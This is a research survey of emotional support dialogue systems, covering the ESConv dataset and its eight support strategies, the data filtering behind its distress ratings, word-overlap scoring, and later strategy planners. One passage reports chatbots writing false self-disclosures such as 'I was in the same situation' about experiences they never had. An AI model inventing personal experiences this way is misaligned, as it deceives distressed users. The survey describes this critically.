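# Emotional Support Conversation Systems: Strategy-Controlled Dialogue and Its Limits in Peer Support

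## From empathetic replies to emotional support conversation

Emotional support conversation (ESC) is a natural language processing task in which a program talks with a distressed person and tries to lower their distress by exploring the problem, comforting them and helping them act. Researchers at Tsinghua University, the University of California, Davis, and Columbia University defined the task in 2021. A typical ESC system chooses a named strategy, such as asking a question or reflecting a feeling, before it writes each reply.

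Suppose a woman types that her manager has cut her shifts and she cannot stop thinking about the rent. A chatbot trained to be empathetic might answer that it is sorry to hear this and that it sounds really stressful. The reply is kind and appropriate, but it would suit almost any bad news. An emotional support system would first ask how many hours she has lost and whether the cut is permanent. If she answered that she had lost two days a week and nobody would tell her for how long, the system would say that fear makes sense when money is this uncertain. It would then suggest that she could ask for next month's hours in writing, so that she has something to show her landlord if she can't pay the full rent.

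### Emotional chatting, empathetic dialogue and ESC

Before 2021 computer scientists had already worked on two neighbouring tasks, and all three are easy to confuse.

In emotional chatting, a program receives a message and the name of an emotion, and must write a reply that expresses that emotion. *Emotional Chatting Machine* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2017) frames this as estimating P(Y | X, e), the probability of a reply Y given a message X and an emotion category e, which can be angry, disgust, happy, like, sad or other. In its example, a user has had the "worst day ever" and arrived late because of traffic. The model replied "I am always here to support you" for the category "like" and "Sometimes life just sucks" for "disgust", while a basic model with no emotion input replied "You were late."

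Zhou and colleagues supplied the emotion as an input and deliberately put off the question of how a chatbot should choose it, because a friend may respond to a sad story with sympathy, an irritable stranger with anger and an enemy with pleasure. A model could therefore do this task perfectly and still make the user feel worse.

An empathetic dialogue system has to recognise what the user feels and reply accordingly. Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) made this a standard research problem with EmpatheticDialogues, the dataset they introduced in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*. They hired 810 crowdworkers in the United States. Each worker picked an emotion from a short menu, drawn from a list of 32 that ran from "proud" to "devastated", and described in one to three sentences a time they had felt it. The worker then told the story to a second worker, who had to reply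 without seeing the emotion label or the description. The 24,850 resulting conversations are spread fairly evenly over the 32 emotions.

Rashkin and colleagues asked online raters to score single replies from 1 to 5 on whether they showed understanding of the speaker's feelings. A model that was trained only on Reddit conversations and wrote its own replies averaged 2.31. After further training on EmpatheticDialogues, the same model averaged 3.25. The best automatic system, which picked its replies from the dataset instead of writing them, averaged 4.03, close to the human listeners' 4.19. But the raters were judging replies to somebody else's story, and Rashkin and colleagues did not ask the speakers whether they felt better, so the scores measure only how understanding a reply looks to a bystander.

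The conversations are also very short, averaging 4.31 utterances. In one training example, the speaker has been hearing strange noises in the house at night. The listener agrees that this is scary and asks what it might be. When the speaker does not know, the listener says "I'm sorry to hear that" and that they wish they could help, and the conversation ends without the listener offering any help.

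*Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) defines emotional support conversation (ESC) by its effect on the person seeking help. The seeker arrives with a negative emotion, an intensity for that emotion (for instance from 1 to 5) and an underlying problem, none of which the supporter, human or machine, knows beforehand. The conversation is effective if the intensity is lower at the end. Liu and colleagues also give what they call a more concrete version of this test, in which the supporter identifies the problem, comforts the seeker and offers solutions or suggestions. The two tests can give different results. A supporter may complete every step and leave the seeker as anxious as before, and a seeker may calm down simply because twenty minutes have passed. Much of the later difficulty in evaluating these systems is already present in this definition.

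### Why empathy alone was not enough

Liu and colleagues treated empathetic responding as a necessary part of emotional support, but argued that a supporter who does nothing else will fail in two ways.

Emotional support can fail when the supporter skips exploration, because someone who does not know what happened cannot understand the seeker's feelings and can only guess at advice. Telling someone to go for a walk and relax may be useless, and in the wrong circumstances offensive or harmful. Support can also fail when it stops at comfort. Liu and colleagues expected that the seeker's mood may not improve much if they leave with no idea of what to do next, because the problem that caused it remains.

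The paper that introduced ESConv, a dataset whose conversations average nearly thirty utterances, illustrates the point with one of them. A student whose school had closed without warning in the pandemic rated their anxiety at 5. The supporter asked about the frustration, sympathised, said they would have felt the same, and suggested talking to parents or a close friend. By the end, the student's rating had fallen to 2. The example is a good illustration but weak evidence, since a single rating before and after cannot show which of the supporter's moves helped, or whether plain sympathy at the same length would have done as well. Better evidence comes from the paper's human evaluation, in which people who chatted with two versions of a model tended to prefer the one that chose strategies.

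Burleson's (2003) review, *The experience and effects of emotional support*, describes emotional support as expressions of care, concern, love and interest, including listening to distressed people and actively exploring their feelings. By that definition, a good empathetic listener already explores. The gap between empathetic dialogue and ESC therefore comes partly from how Rashkin and colleagues collected their data, since four utterances leave little room to find anything out. ESC clearly goes further in its last step, helping the person act.

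Liu and colleagues also had a practical reason for building a new dataset. They argued that most people have to learn how to support others well, and that existing online conversations came from people who had not. A model trained on those conversations would learn to respond like untrained helpers. They turned to counselling psychology for a list of skills worth learning.

### Hill's helping skills and the missing insight stage

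Clara Hill, a psychologist at the University of Maryland, developed a model for teaching beginners how to help a client in conversation. It grew mainly out of Robert Carkhuff's Human Relations Training of the 1960s, which drew on Carl Rogers's idea of the helper as a sounding board. Hill, Spangler and colleagues (2014) describe the three stages of Hill's model in *Training Undergraduate Students to Use Insight Skills*.

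In the exploration stage, the helper builds a relationship with the client and encourages them to tell their story by asking open questions, restating what they say and reflecting their feelings. The insight stage is meant to give the client a new view of the situation. The helper may challenge a contradiction in the client's thinking, interpret the motives behind a pattern of behaviour, or talk openly about the relationship between helper and client, which Hill calls immediacy. In the action stage, the helper supports change by giving information and direct guidance on, for example, relaxing, rehearsing a new behaviour or making a decision.

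Liu and colleagues kept exploration and action but replaced insight with a stage they called comforting, which they defined as support through empathy and understanding. They argued that insight usually means reinterpreting another person's behaviour and feelings, which is difficult and risky for an inexperienced supporter. They also dropped the skill of challenging because they considered it too hard for an average person. They took seven strategies from the remaining skills and added an eighth category for pleasantries and anything else.

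Hill's research supports the view that insight skills are hard to learn. Interpretation requires some knowledge of theories of psychopathology and psychotherapy, and students must learn exploration skills before any of the insight skills. In an earlier study that Hill and colleagues recount, undergraduates grew steadily more confident while they learned exploration skills, lost some confidence during insight training, and were most confident after learning action skills. Leaving insight out of a dialogue model in 2021 was a sensible precaution, since its training data would come from crowdworkers with a short tutorial.

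Reflecting feelings belongs to exploration in Hill's model, though, so the new middle stage mostly extends work begun in the stage before. The change also removes the moves that might alter how a person sees their trouble, along with immediacy, the one skill in the model that addresses the relationship between the two speakers. Losing immediacy hardly matters in a single chat with a stranger, but it might matter a good deal between two people who have been talking for months.

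Hill and colleagues note that students can quickly learn to produce a grammatically correct reflection of feeling but still find it hard to use one with a real client. This caution applies to any system built on a list of strategies. Their courses therefore teach flexibility and attention to the client's reactions alongside the individual skills. The sixth edition of the textbook, *Helping Skills Facilitating Exploration, Insight, and Action* (Hill, Chui and Gerstenblith, 2024), also replaced the model's sequence of stages with a more fluid set of goals. Liu and colleagues had likewise told their supporters that they could change the order of stages to suit the seeker.

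### Kinds of social support

Emotional support is one of five categories in the Social Support Behavior Code, along with informational, esteem, network and tangible support. Researchers often use the code to classify the support people give each other in online health discussions, as *Mapping Peer Support in Antidepressant Discussions on Reddit* (2026) does. *The miscarriage circle of care* (2022) groups informational and tangible support as help that tries to solve the problem, and emotional, esteem and network support as help that consoles without solving it.

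In *A Comparative Analysis of Peer Support in Forum-based and Chat-based Mental Health*, Li (2026) adds a further kind of support, companionship, which is leisure that people share for its own sake. Li treats it as distinct because the other kinds all respond to some difficulty, while companionship need not. Companionship was not rare in the 40 Chinese online mental health communities that Li compared. Chat groups fostered more of it than forums did, while forums fostered more informational and emotional support.

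| Kind of support | What the helper gives | Place in the 2021 ESC framework |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | Sympathy, empathy, encouragement, closeness | The comforting stage, and much of exploration |
| Esteem | Compliments, validation, relief from guilt | The strategy Affirmation and Reassurance |
| Informational | Advice, facts, referrals, a fresh assessment of the situation | The strategies Providing Suggestions and Information |
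| Network | A promise to be there, access to companions, reminders of people who care | Mostly advice to turn to somebody else |
| Tangible | Loans, practical tasks | None |
| Companionship | Shared leisure and presence | None, apart from pleasantries |

The name "emotional support conversation" is a little narrow, since the action stage consists largely of informational support. The code also counts re-evaluating a situation as ordinary informational support. Re-evaluation is close to the insight work that Liu and colleagues thought too risky for inexperienced helpers, and its inclusion in the code suggests that friends and forum members attempt it anyway, whether or not they do it well.

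The omission of companionship is harder to fix. An ESC conversation begins because someone feels bad and succeeds when they feel less bad. Two people keeping each other company have no such end point, so adding a ninth strategy would not be enough.

### Peer support and the aim of the founding paper

Definitions of peer support vary. *Peer Support in Mental Health*, a 2020 literature review, defines it as a system of giving and receiving help that rests on respect, shared responsibility and agreement about what is helpful. A peer in this sense is an equal, someone with a similar background or social position, and each person helps the other.

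Health services often use "peer support" for something less mutual. *The effectiveness, implementation, and experiences of peer support approaches for mental health* (2024) describes peer support workers, whom services employ to help others by drawing on their own experience of mental health difficulties. *Mums 4 Mums* (2011), a report on a trial of telephone support for women with postnatal depression, quotes a definition that requires experiential knowledge of the problem and similar characteristics, but does not require help to go both ways. In all these uses, the helper has shared experience or equal standing with the person helped. In the fuller sense, which matters most for a comparison with machines, each person may both give and receive help.

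Liu and colleagues did not design ESC as a form of professional counselling. They had in mind the everyday help that people get from "peers, friends, or families". In their ethics statement, they listed professional and peer support as different levels of help, warned that some levels may be too risky for a system to deliver, and described their own goal as modest.

The method does not fit the aim well. The phrase "peers, friends, or families" names relationships, and friends and families support each other over years. In ESC, one person in each conversation only gives support and the other only receives it. The strategies come from a course for future therapists, and the supporters had to pass an examination before they could take part. A charitable reading is that the phrase described a level of expertise, the kind of help a sensible person can give without a licence, even though its words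 name relationships. ESC would then not need to imitate a friendship.

### Two claims to test

The first claim is that explicit strategies improve on generic empathy, meaning warm replies with no plan for what kind of help to give. Generic empathy has become harder to improve on since 2021. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 146 studies that built or adapted dialogue models for emotional support and mental health, including 9 from 2020 and 62 from 2023. Over that period researchers moved from specialised models with built-in empathy mechanisms to general-purpose language models, which write far more fluent sympathy than the systems Rashkin and colleagues tested. A strategy label that helped a small model in 2021 may add little to a large one.

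The other claim is that neither generic empathy nor strategy control carries over to sustained peer support, which continues for weeks or months within a relationship. Whether this is true depends on where the benefit of support comes from. If it comes from the moves themselves, such as good questions and well-timed reassurance, then a system that makes them well today should be able to do so next month, and it mainly lacks memory. If much of it comes from the person making them, who has been through the same thing and may need help in return, then choosing better strategies will not supply it. Burleson's review leans towards the second explanation, since it treats emotional support as a basic part of close relationships and cites research linking supportive networks to better health. But such findings cannot separate the effect of the message from the effect of the person who sends it, because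 people in supportive networks receive both together.

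## The ESConv conversations and the eight support strategies

Liu and colleagues published the ESConv dataset together with their definition of the task, and used it for the first test of the claim that explicit strategies improve on generic empathy. ESConv soon became the field's usual training and test material, so many later systems have inherited its list of strategies and its standard for a good conversation. Lee and colleagues' review puts the studies that use ESConv in a separate category, and *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the example of real human support in a comparison of ten counselling datasets.

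### The eight strategies

Supporters in ESConv labeled each message they sent with one of eight strategies. The table below adapts Liu and colleagues' definitions and adds an invented example of each strategy, addressed to the woman whose manager has cut her shifts. The last two columns give each strategy's share of supporter messages in the two versions of the dataset, the 1,053 conversations described in the 2021 paper and the 1,300 now publicly available.

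| Strategy | What the supporter does | Example | Share, 1,053 version | Share, 1,300 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks for information that helps the seeker set out the problem | "How many hours have you lost?" | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| Restatement or Paraphrasing | Repeats the seeker's account more briefly | "So it's two days a week, with no end date." | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Reflection of Feelings | Puts the seeker's feelings into words | "You sound frightened about the rent." | 7.8% | 7.8% |
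| Self-disclosure | Shares a similar experience or feeling | "They cut my hours last year and I barely slept." | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| Affirmation and Reassurance | Points to the seeker's strengths and encourages them | "You've never missed a payment, and you're already planning ahead." | 16.1% | 15.4% |
| Providing Suggestions | Proposes a step without telling the seeker what to do | "Could you ask for next month's hours in writing?" | 15.6% | 16.1% |
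| Information | Offers facts, opinions or resources, or answers a question | "Some charities give one-off grants for rent." | 6.1% | 6.6% |
| Others | Exchanges pleasantries, or does anything the other labels miss | "You're welcome. Good luck tomorrow." | 18.1% | 18.2% |

The shares for the larger version come from CoAI Group's *Emotional-Support-Conversation* (2021), the page from which the Tsinghua researchers distribute the data.

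Supporters tended to explore first, mainly by asking questions, and to make suggestions once they knew the situation. Affirmation and reassurance kept a fairly steady share throughout. The order of strategies varied widely. The most common sequence of three was a question, then affirmation, then another question, and it made up only about 2% of all three-strategy sequences.

The labels are less distinct in practice than they look in the table. In the conversation about the closed school, the supporter wrote "I can see how that would make you frustrated" and labelled it Restatement or Paraphrasing. Liu and colleagues illustrate Reflection of Feelings with "I understand how anxious you are", which does much the same thing. They asked newly qualified supporters to check 2,545 labels, about one in six, and changed 139 that more than three-quarters of the reviewers disagreed with.

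Each strategy also has typical words or phrases, such as "it sounds" for restatements, "maybe" for suggestions, and "my" and "me" for self-disclosures. A model can learn to use these without learning when a restatement would help, much as Hill's students could produce a correct reflection of feeling before they could use one well.

Nearly a fifth of the messages are labeled Others, which tells the reader very little about what the supporter was trying to do. Wang, Young and colleagues (2026), who recoded a sample of the messages in *Beyond Feeling Better*, point out that the list also has no label for reappraisal, which means helping someone see their situation differently. That label is missing because ESConv's designers chose to leave out Hill's insight stage.

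Self-disclosure is the strategy most like talk between peers. Gong and colleagues note that it is common in peer support, while the norms of professional counselling discourage it. It also transfers worst to a machine, because a chatbot can write that its hours were cut last year, but this never happened to it. In one of the 2021 test conversations, a participant described a friend who drank too much, and the chatbot replied, "I was in the same situation".

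### How Liu and colleagues collected the conversations

Liu and colleagues hired crowdworkers for both roles and trained the supporters first. Their tutorial had eleven short lessons, one for each of the three stages and each of the eight strategies. Every lesson included a conversation excerpt and a quiz question. They modelled the tutorial on the training at 7 Cups, an online service where volunteers listen to people in distress. Of 5,449 applicants, 425 (7.8%) passed.

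Before each chat, the seeker filled in a survey. They chose one of five problems and one of seven emotions, rated the emotion's intensity from 1 to 5, described the situation in their own words, and said whether the problem was current. It was current in 75.2% of the conversations, and in the rest the seeker drew on an earlier experience.

The pair then talked by text. The supporter had to pick a strategy before writing each message, so the label records what the supporter meant to do, which an annotator reading the chat later could only guess. Liu and colleagues encouraged supporters who wanted to combine strategies to send several messages in a row. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) reports that 17.7% of supporter turns in the 1,300-conversation version contain two or more strategies.

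After every two messages from the supporter, the seeker rated how helpful they were from one to five stars. When the chat ended, the seeker rated the intensity of the emotion again and scored the supporter's understanding and the relevance of their messages. The supporter rated how much detail the seeker had given.

Liu and colleagues kept 1,053 conversations, which average 29.8 messages and 22.6 minutes. Supporters wrote about 20 words per message and seekers about 16. The most common problems were ongoing depression (29.1%), a job crisis (22.1%) and a breakup (20.5%), followed by problems with friends and academic pressure. Liu and colleagues suspected that the pandemic explained why depression and job worries ranked highest.

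A second round of collection brought the public release to 1,300 conversations. Of the 247 additions, 152 concern the original five problems and 95 concern new ones, such as sleep problems, procrastination and trouble with parents. Some of the new topics have very few conversations, and school bullying has only two. *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025) reports that conversations in this version range from 16 to 120 messages, with an average of 29.5 and a median of 27. Later researchers generally use this larger version, but the distress ratings and the 2021 experiments come from the smaller one.

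### The fall in distress

Seekers in the 1,053-conversation version of ESConv rated their distress on a scale of 1 to 5, averaging 4.04 before the conversation and 2.14 after it. Liu and colleagues took this large drop as evidence that the support worked, but they had used improvement to help decide which conversations to keep.

They started with 2,472 conversations and dropped 1,130 that the seeker had not finished or that had fewer than 16 messages. Some of those seekers probably left because the chat was not helping them. An automatic check then went through the remaining 1,342. To pass, a conversation had to meet at least three of these four conditions:

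- the seeker's distress had fallen by at least one point;
- the seeker had scored the supporter's understanding at 3 or more out of 5;
- the seeker had scored the relevance of the supporter's messages at 4 or more;
- the supporter's messages averaged at least eight words.

The seeker's messages also had to average at least six words. If the seeker had skipped the final survey, their last star ratings had to be high. Another 289 conversations failed the check.

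Liu and colleagues chose these thresholds by having three trained annotators judge whether 100 sampled conversations gave effective support, then looking for rules that matched those judgements. The chosen rules had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.576 with the annotators, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so the filter only roughly matched human judgement.

A conversation that left the seeker no better could still pass by meeting the other three conditions, and 130 did. When Liu and colleagues reread these, they concluded that most of the seekers had misunderstood the scale and given a high number to mean a good mood. They revised the ratings in 92% of the 130, based on the seekers' comments and star ratings. Their explanation is plausible, since people do misread scales like this one. But the researchers, not the seekers, decided the final distress ratings in about 120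 conversations, more than a tenth of the dataset, and presumably changed them in the direction of improvement.

Nobody can now recover the true average, but a calculation gives a rough idea of how much the filtering could matter. If the seekers in the 289 rejected conversations felt no better on average, the mean fall across all 1,342 would be about 1.5 points. If that was also true of the 1,130 short or unfinished chats, the mean fall across all 2,472 would be about 0.8. Neither estimate has a comparison group.

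Seekers also rated generously, marking about 80% of what they received as good or excellent. Professionals were more critical. In *Multi-Level Feedback Generation with Large Language Models for Empowering Novice Peer Counselors*, Chaszczewicz, Shah and colleagues (2024) asked two practitioners, each with more than ten years' experience, to give feedback on 400 ESConv conversations, working from drafts by GPT-4. Although the team had already removed chats that were jokey, ungrammatical or off topic, the practitioners judged that 42.3% of the 8,179 messages they assessed needed improvement. They praised the supporters' empathy 3,313 times and criticised it 1,185 times, but praised their suggestions only 259 times and criticised them 1,159 times.

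The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from two assessors working from a machine's first draft. The assessors also applied the standards of counselling supervision, by which much ordinary advice between friends would score poorly. Still, it is believable that the supporters were mostly kind but often gave advice too quickly or too bluntly. A model that imitates them closely will do the same.

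### Choosing a strategy, then writing the reply

To find out whether the strategy labels helped, Liu and colleagues took small versions of two dialogue models, DialoGPT and BlenderBot, and trained them further on ESConv. BlenderBot had already had some training in empathetic replies. Without labels, such a model estimates the probability of a reply y, given the conversation so far x, one word at a time:

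P(y | x) = ∏ᵢ P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here yᵢ is the i-th word of the reply, and each word depends on the conversation and on the words before it. In the strategy version, Liu and colleagues put a marker for the strategy, s, in front of every reply in the training data, so that the model learned to produce the strategy and the reply together:

P(s, y | x) = P(s | x) × ∏ᵢ P(yᵢ | x, s, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

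The first factor, P(s | x), is the choice of strategy. After the woman's first message about her shifts, the model might give Question a probability of 0.5 and Reflection of Feelings 0.2, and divide the rest among the other six. It then draws one strategy at random according to these probabilities. If it draws Question, every later word depends partly on the marker for Question, so the model tends to write a question.

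In effect, the strategy is one extra word at the start of the reply. This adds little overhead and lets a developer override the model's choice by supplying a different word. Liu and colleagues used this to build two comparison versions. One received the strategy that the human supporter had chosen at that point in the conversation, and the other received a strategy picked at random, in proportion to how often each strategy occurs in ESConv.

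Liu and colleagues severely limited the context available in training by cutting the conversations into pieces of five messages, each a supporter's reply and the four messages before it. The model therefore could not learn how something the seeker mentioned ten messages earlier should affect the next reply, although a typical conversation had nearly thirty messages.

### Word-overlap scores

Liu and colleagues first scored the models automatically, by comparing each generated reply with the one the human supporter had written. Their main measure was BLEU, which researchers originally devised for machine translation. BLEU-2, the variant they used, counts shared words and shared pairs of neighbouring words. *FiSMiness* (2025), a later paper on the same task, sets out the calculation, which for BLEU-2 comes to:

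BLEU-2 = BP × √(p₁ × p₂)

Here p₁ is the proportion of words in the generated reply that also occur in the human reply, p₂ is the same proportion for pairs of adjacent words, and BP is a penalty applied when the generated reply is shorter than the human one. Researchers usually multiply the score by 100.

Suppose the human supporter wrote "that sounds really hard". If a model wrote "that sounds really tough", it would match three of the four words and two of the three word pairs, and would score about 71. "I'm so sorry, what happened?" would score 0, though many people would prefer it.

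| BLEU-2 score | DialoGPT | BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ESConv without strategies | 5.13 | 5.45 |
| Chooses its own strategy | 5.00 | 5.35 |
| Receives the human supporter's strategy | 5.52 | 6.31 |

The models that chose their own strategies scored slightly lower than the models without strategies. On ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two replies share in the same order (with gaps allowed), the strategy version of DialoGPT again scored slightly lower, while the two versions of BlenderBot scored almost the same.

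Liu and colleagues' explanation is reasonable. If the model picks a different strategy from the human, the two replies will share few words, however good the model's reply is. This must have happened often, because when Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024) reran the BlenderBot version for *CauESC*, it picked the human's strategy only 31% of the time.

Liu and colleagues read the higher scores in the last row as a sign of how useful strategies are. The scores are weaker evidence than this suggests, because the human supporter's strategy helps the model predict the supporter's words. A model told that the supporter asked a question will write a question, and questions share phrases such as "do you" and "are you". The overlap with the human's reply would rise even if the labels did nothing for the person in distress.

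A later comparison suggests that these scores have little to do with the quality of support. *FEEL* (2024) compared automatic scores with a human ranking of seven models. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orders were identical, was −0.08 for BLEU-2 and −0.20 for ROUGE-L. With only seven models, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

The scores also change with the data and the settings. Chen and colleagues obtained a BLEU-2 of 5.80 for the BlenderBot model that had scored 5.35 in 2021. They used the 1,300-conversation version of the dataset, a different split between training and test conversations, and different text-generation settings. The difference between the two scores is more than four times the 0.10 gap between the model's versions with and without strategies.

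Researchers still report word overlap, usually alongside other measures. The system in *FACES* (2026) trails a rival on BLEU-2 and ROUGE-L but beats it on several other measures. The paper defends the lower scores by arguing that a supportive reply need not match the reference wording. *ESC-Skills* (2026) combines scores from an AI judge with ratings by three people, who scored 100 sampled ESConv turns for empathy, helpfulness and overall quality.

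### The first human test

Liu and colleagues also recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and had each one chat with two versions of BlenderBot in random order. The participants then chose which version was more fluent, which explored their problem in more depth, which comforted them better, which made more helpful suggestions, and whose support they preferred overall. Each comparison used 100 conversations. The table shows how often the version that chose its own strategies won and lost. The remaining conversations were ties.

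| Strategy version's wins and losses | Against BlenderBot without ESConv training | Against BlenderBot trained on ESConv without strategies | Against random strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 73 to 20 | 51 to 34 | 56 to 36 |
| Exploring the problem | 65 to 25 | 50 to 34 | 54 to 37 |
| Comforting | 75 to 20 | 54 to 34 | 47 to 39 |
| Suggestions | 72 to 21 | 47 to 39 | 48 to 27 |
| Fluency | 71 to 24 | 52 to 35 | 53 to 35 |

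The first column combines two changes, since the winning model had both the ESConv conversations and the strategy labels. The second column isolates the labels, where the advantage is much smaller. Only the result for comforting is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the overall preference is significant only at the 10% level.

The strategy version beat the untrained chatbot by odds of 73 to 20, or about 3.7 to 1, and the version trained without strategies by 51 to 34, or 1.5 to 1. Liu and colleagues did not compare the two losing versions directly. If odds multiply from one comparison to the next, as chess ratings assume, the version trained without strategies would have beaten the untrained chatbot by about 2.4 to 1. By this rough estimate, training on the conversations accounts for most of the improvement, and strategy control adds a modest amount.

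The third column suggests that this modest gain came from using strategies that fit the moment. The strategy version beat random strategies by about the same margin as it beat no strategies, so a poorly chosen label seems to help no more than having no label. Choosing at the right time mattered more for exploring the problem and making suggestions than for comforting, where the random version did nearly as well. This makes sense because people welcome a kind remark at almost any point but usually don't want advice in the second message. The trained model had learned some of this timing and, in its conversations with participants, used the strategies at much the same stages as the human supporters had.

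The conversation about the friend who drank shows what training on ESConv changed. Without it, BlenderBot kept talking about itself. The participant objected that the bot was supposed to be helping, but it soon went back to its own troubles and described how hard it was to meet people in the city. The strategy version asked whether the friend drank at home or at work, and acknowledged that the participant was exhausted. It sometimes gave poor support too. When the participant wondered about cutting off contact for a while, it called this "a great idea" without asking what might happen to the friend.

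These results date from 2021, and the BlenderBot model had about 90 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than even the first ChatGPT. A larger model may gain less from the same training. Liu and colleagues also defined success as a fall in distress, but they reported only which chatbot people preferred, without before-and-after ratings of the participants' distress.

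### What a single chat between crowdworkers leaves out

Liu and colleagues wanted to model the help that peers, friends and families give, but the people in ESConv were strangers doing a paid task. Chaszczewicz and colleagues had to delete messages about the task itself, in which one worker asked the other to press the quit button, reminded them about the survey, or wrote that they needed to "chat a bit more" before they could wrap up. In such chats, the length of the support depended on the platform's rules.

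Roles were fixed within each conversation. Of the 854 workers, 425 acted as supporters and 532 as seekers, so 103 took both roles in different conversations. Seekers rated their distress before and after, while supporters answered only one question, about how much detail the seeker had given. The dataset therefore cannot show whether helping made supporters feel better or wore them out.

The quality rules also exclude some ordinary kinds of peer support. A friend who answers "ugh, same" and then "call me tonight" would fail the requirement that messages average at least eight words. An exchange of ten short messages would be discarded, however much it had helped.

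ESConv also has no follow-up conversations. About one in six supporter messages is a suggestion, but seekers never come back in a later conversation to report whether they tried it. A friend of the woman with the reduced shifts would ask a week later whether the manager had put anything in writing, and would remember the answer the next time the rent was due.

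## How a system chooses its next strategy

Liu and colleagues' 2021 model chose a strategy using only the last four messages. It did not track how the seeker felt or consider how the seeker might react. Later researchers tried to add both abilities. Most of them trained and tested their models on ESConv, and many judged a choice by whether it matched the one the human supporter had made at that point.

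### Mixed strategies and planning ahead

In 2022 Tu and colleagues published MISC, a system that blends strategies instead of picking one. It takes in the conversation, the seeker's pre-chat description of the problem, and inferences about the seeker's state of mind. The inferences come from COMET, a language model trained to generate the likely causes and effects of everyday events. If the woman from the earlier examples types that her manager has cut her shifts, COMET might infer that she feels worried and wants a steady income.

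MISC then gives each strategy a probability and uses all of the probabilities to guide the reply. In simplified form, it computes a blend m:

m = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + p₈v₈

Here pₖ is the probability of strategy k, and vₖ is a list of numbers the model has learned to represent that strategy. If the probabilities are 0.6 for Reflection of Feelings and 0.4 for Question, the model might reply that the uncertainty sounds frightening and then ask how many hours she has lost. But a developer can no longer tell which strategy a reply was supposed to carry out, or easily replace it with another.

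*TransESC* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2023) criticised MISC for using the seeker's description of the problem, because a real supporter learns about it only as the conversation goes on. A model given that description also has less need to explore the problem.

MISC also chose its blend without considering what would follow. Cheng and colleagues (2022) made this objection in *Improving Multi-turn Emotional Support Dialogue Generation with Lookahead Strategy Planning*, which introduced MultiESC. MultiESC estimates how the seeker will respond in later turns if the supporter uses a particular strategy now. The idea comes from A*, a search algorithm often used to plan routes. A* ranks a partial route by adding the distance already covered to an estimate of the distance still to go. MultiESC uses an estimate of the seeker's future feedback in place of the estimated remaining distance.

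A simplified rule of the same kind shows how planning ahead can change a choice:

score(s) = ln P(s | x) + λ × F(s)

P(s | x) is the probability of strategy s given the conversation so far, x. F(s) is the rating, from one to five stars, that the system expects the seeker to give later if the supporter uses s now. The weight λ sets how much F(s) counts in the choice.

Suppose the woman has just said that she has lost two days a week and nobody will tell her for how long. The numbers below are invented, and λ is set to 0.7.

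| Strategy | P(s \| x) | ln P(s \| x) | Expected rating F(s) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.5 | −0.69 | 3.6 | 1.83 |
| Providing Suggestions | 0.3 | −1.20 | 4.4 | 1.88 |
| Reflection of Feelings | 0.2 | −1.61 | 4.0 | 1.19 |

Based on probability alone, the system would ask another question. When it also considers the expected rating, it suggests that she ask for next month's hours in writing. The two scores are close, so if the expected rating for the suggestion were 4.3 instead of 4.4, its score would fall to 1.81 and the system would ask a question instead.

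A planner like this therefore needs good estimates of feedback, and ESConv is a weak source for them. Seekers rated generously, so the ratings do little to distinguish one strategy from another. Seekers also rated only the messages they received, so when a supporter asked a question, the dataset can't show how the seeker would have rated advice instead. The ratings end with the chat, so they don't measure any later effects.

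Cheng and colleagues reported that MultiESC significantly outperformed its competitors in both choosing strategies and writing replies. It did less well in a later paper, *IntentionESC* (Zhang, Wang and Jin, 2025), in which three annotators ranked single replies from four models. MultiESC came last for empathy, with an average rank of 3.59 (1 is best), while BlenderBot averaged 2.25. Both are small models, so size alone probably does not explain the difference.

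### Tracking the seeker

TransESC (Zhao et al., 2023) keeps a record of each recent turn instead of reading the conversation as one long text. For each turn, it stores a representation of what the speaker said, along with the strategy if the speaker was the supporter or the emotion if the speaker was the seeker. The model updates each part of the record in two steps. It first uses earlier entries of the same kind, so that a strategy depends on the strategies before it. It then uses entries of the other kinds, so that a strategy also depends on what the seeker has said and felt. The model predicts the next strategy from the updated record, and that strategy shapes the wording of the reply.

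ESConv has no emotion labels for individual messages, so Zhao and colleagues used software to assign each message one of six, including joy and neutral. They admitted that these labels were rather coarse. In one of their examples, their model, TransESC, detected joy after several comforting turns and moved on to suggestions.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the model with parts removed. Removing the strategy record lowered BLEU-2 from 7.64 to 6.68, while removing the emotion record lowered it to 7.14. The model scored best with a window of two turns, and with five turns the score was 6.98. These results don't show that a supporter can safely forget the rest of the conversation, because the model was small and matching the human's wording may depend mostly on the last thing the seeker said.

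*Mind2* (Hong, Oyshi and colleagues, 2025) describes two systems from 2023, KEMI and PAL, that gave the model more information about the seeker. KEMI adds inferences from COMET and from HEAL, a knowledge graph made for conversations about distress. It also takes account of initiative, meaning which speaker is steering the conversation. A supporter takes the initiative by making a suggestion and mostly leaves it with the seeker by restating what they said. This distinction is useful because a supporter who never takes the initiative may listen well but leave the seeker with no idea what to do.

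PAL infers a persona for the seeker and uses it when writing the reply. For the woman with the reduced shifts, the persona might record that she works hourly shifts and rents her home, so a suggestion about her landlord would fit better than one about her mortgage. Of these early designs, PAL comes closest to tailoring replies to the individual, but it is trained only to use what a stranger reveals in one chat, without carrying that information into later chats.

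### Matching the human supporter's choice

Researchers usually measure strategy choice by accuracy, the percentage of turns on which the model picks the label that the human supporter chose. *Simulating Human-Like Counseling* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists results on ESConv for many systems, including the paper's own, CADSS, which has a separate planner as well as modules that profile the seeker and summarise the conversation.

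| System | Strategy accuracy on ESConv |
|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' strategy model (2021) | 17.69% |
| MISC (2022) | 31.67% |
| TransESC (2023) | 34.71% |
| PAL (2023) | 34.51% |
| GPT-4o, without training on ESConv | 23.72% |
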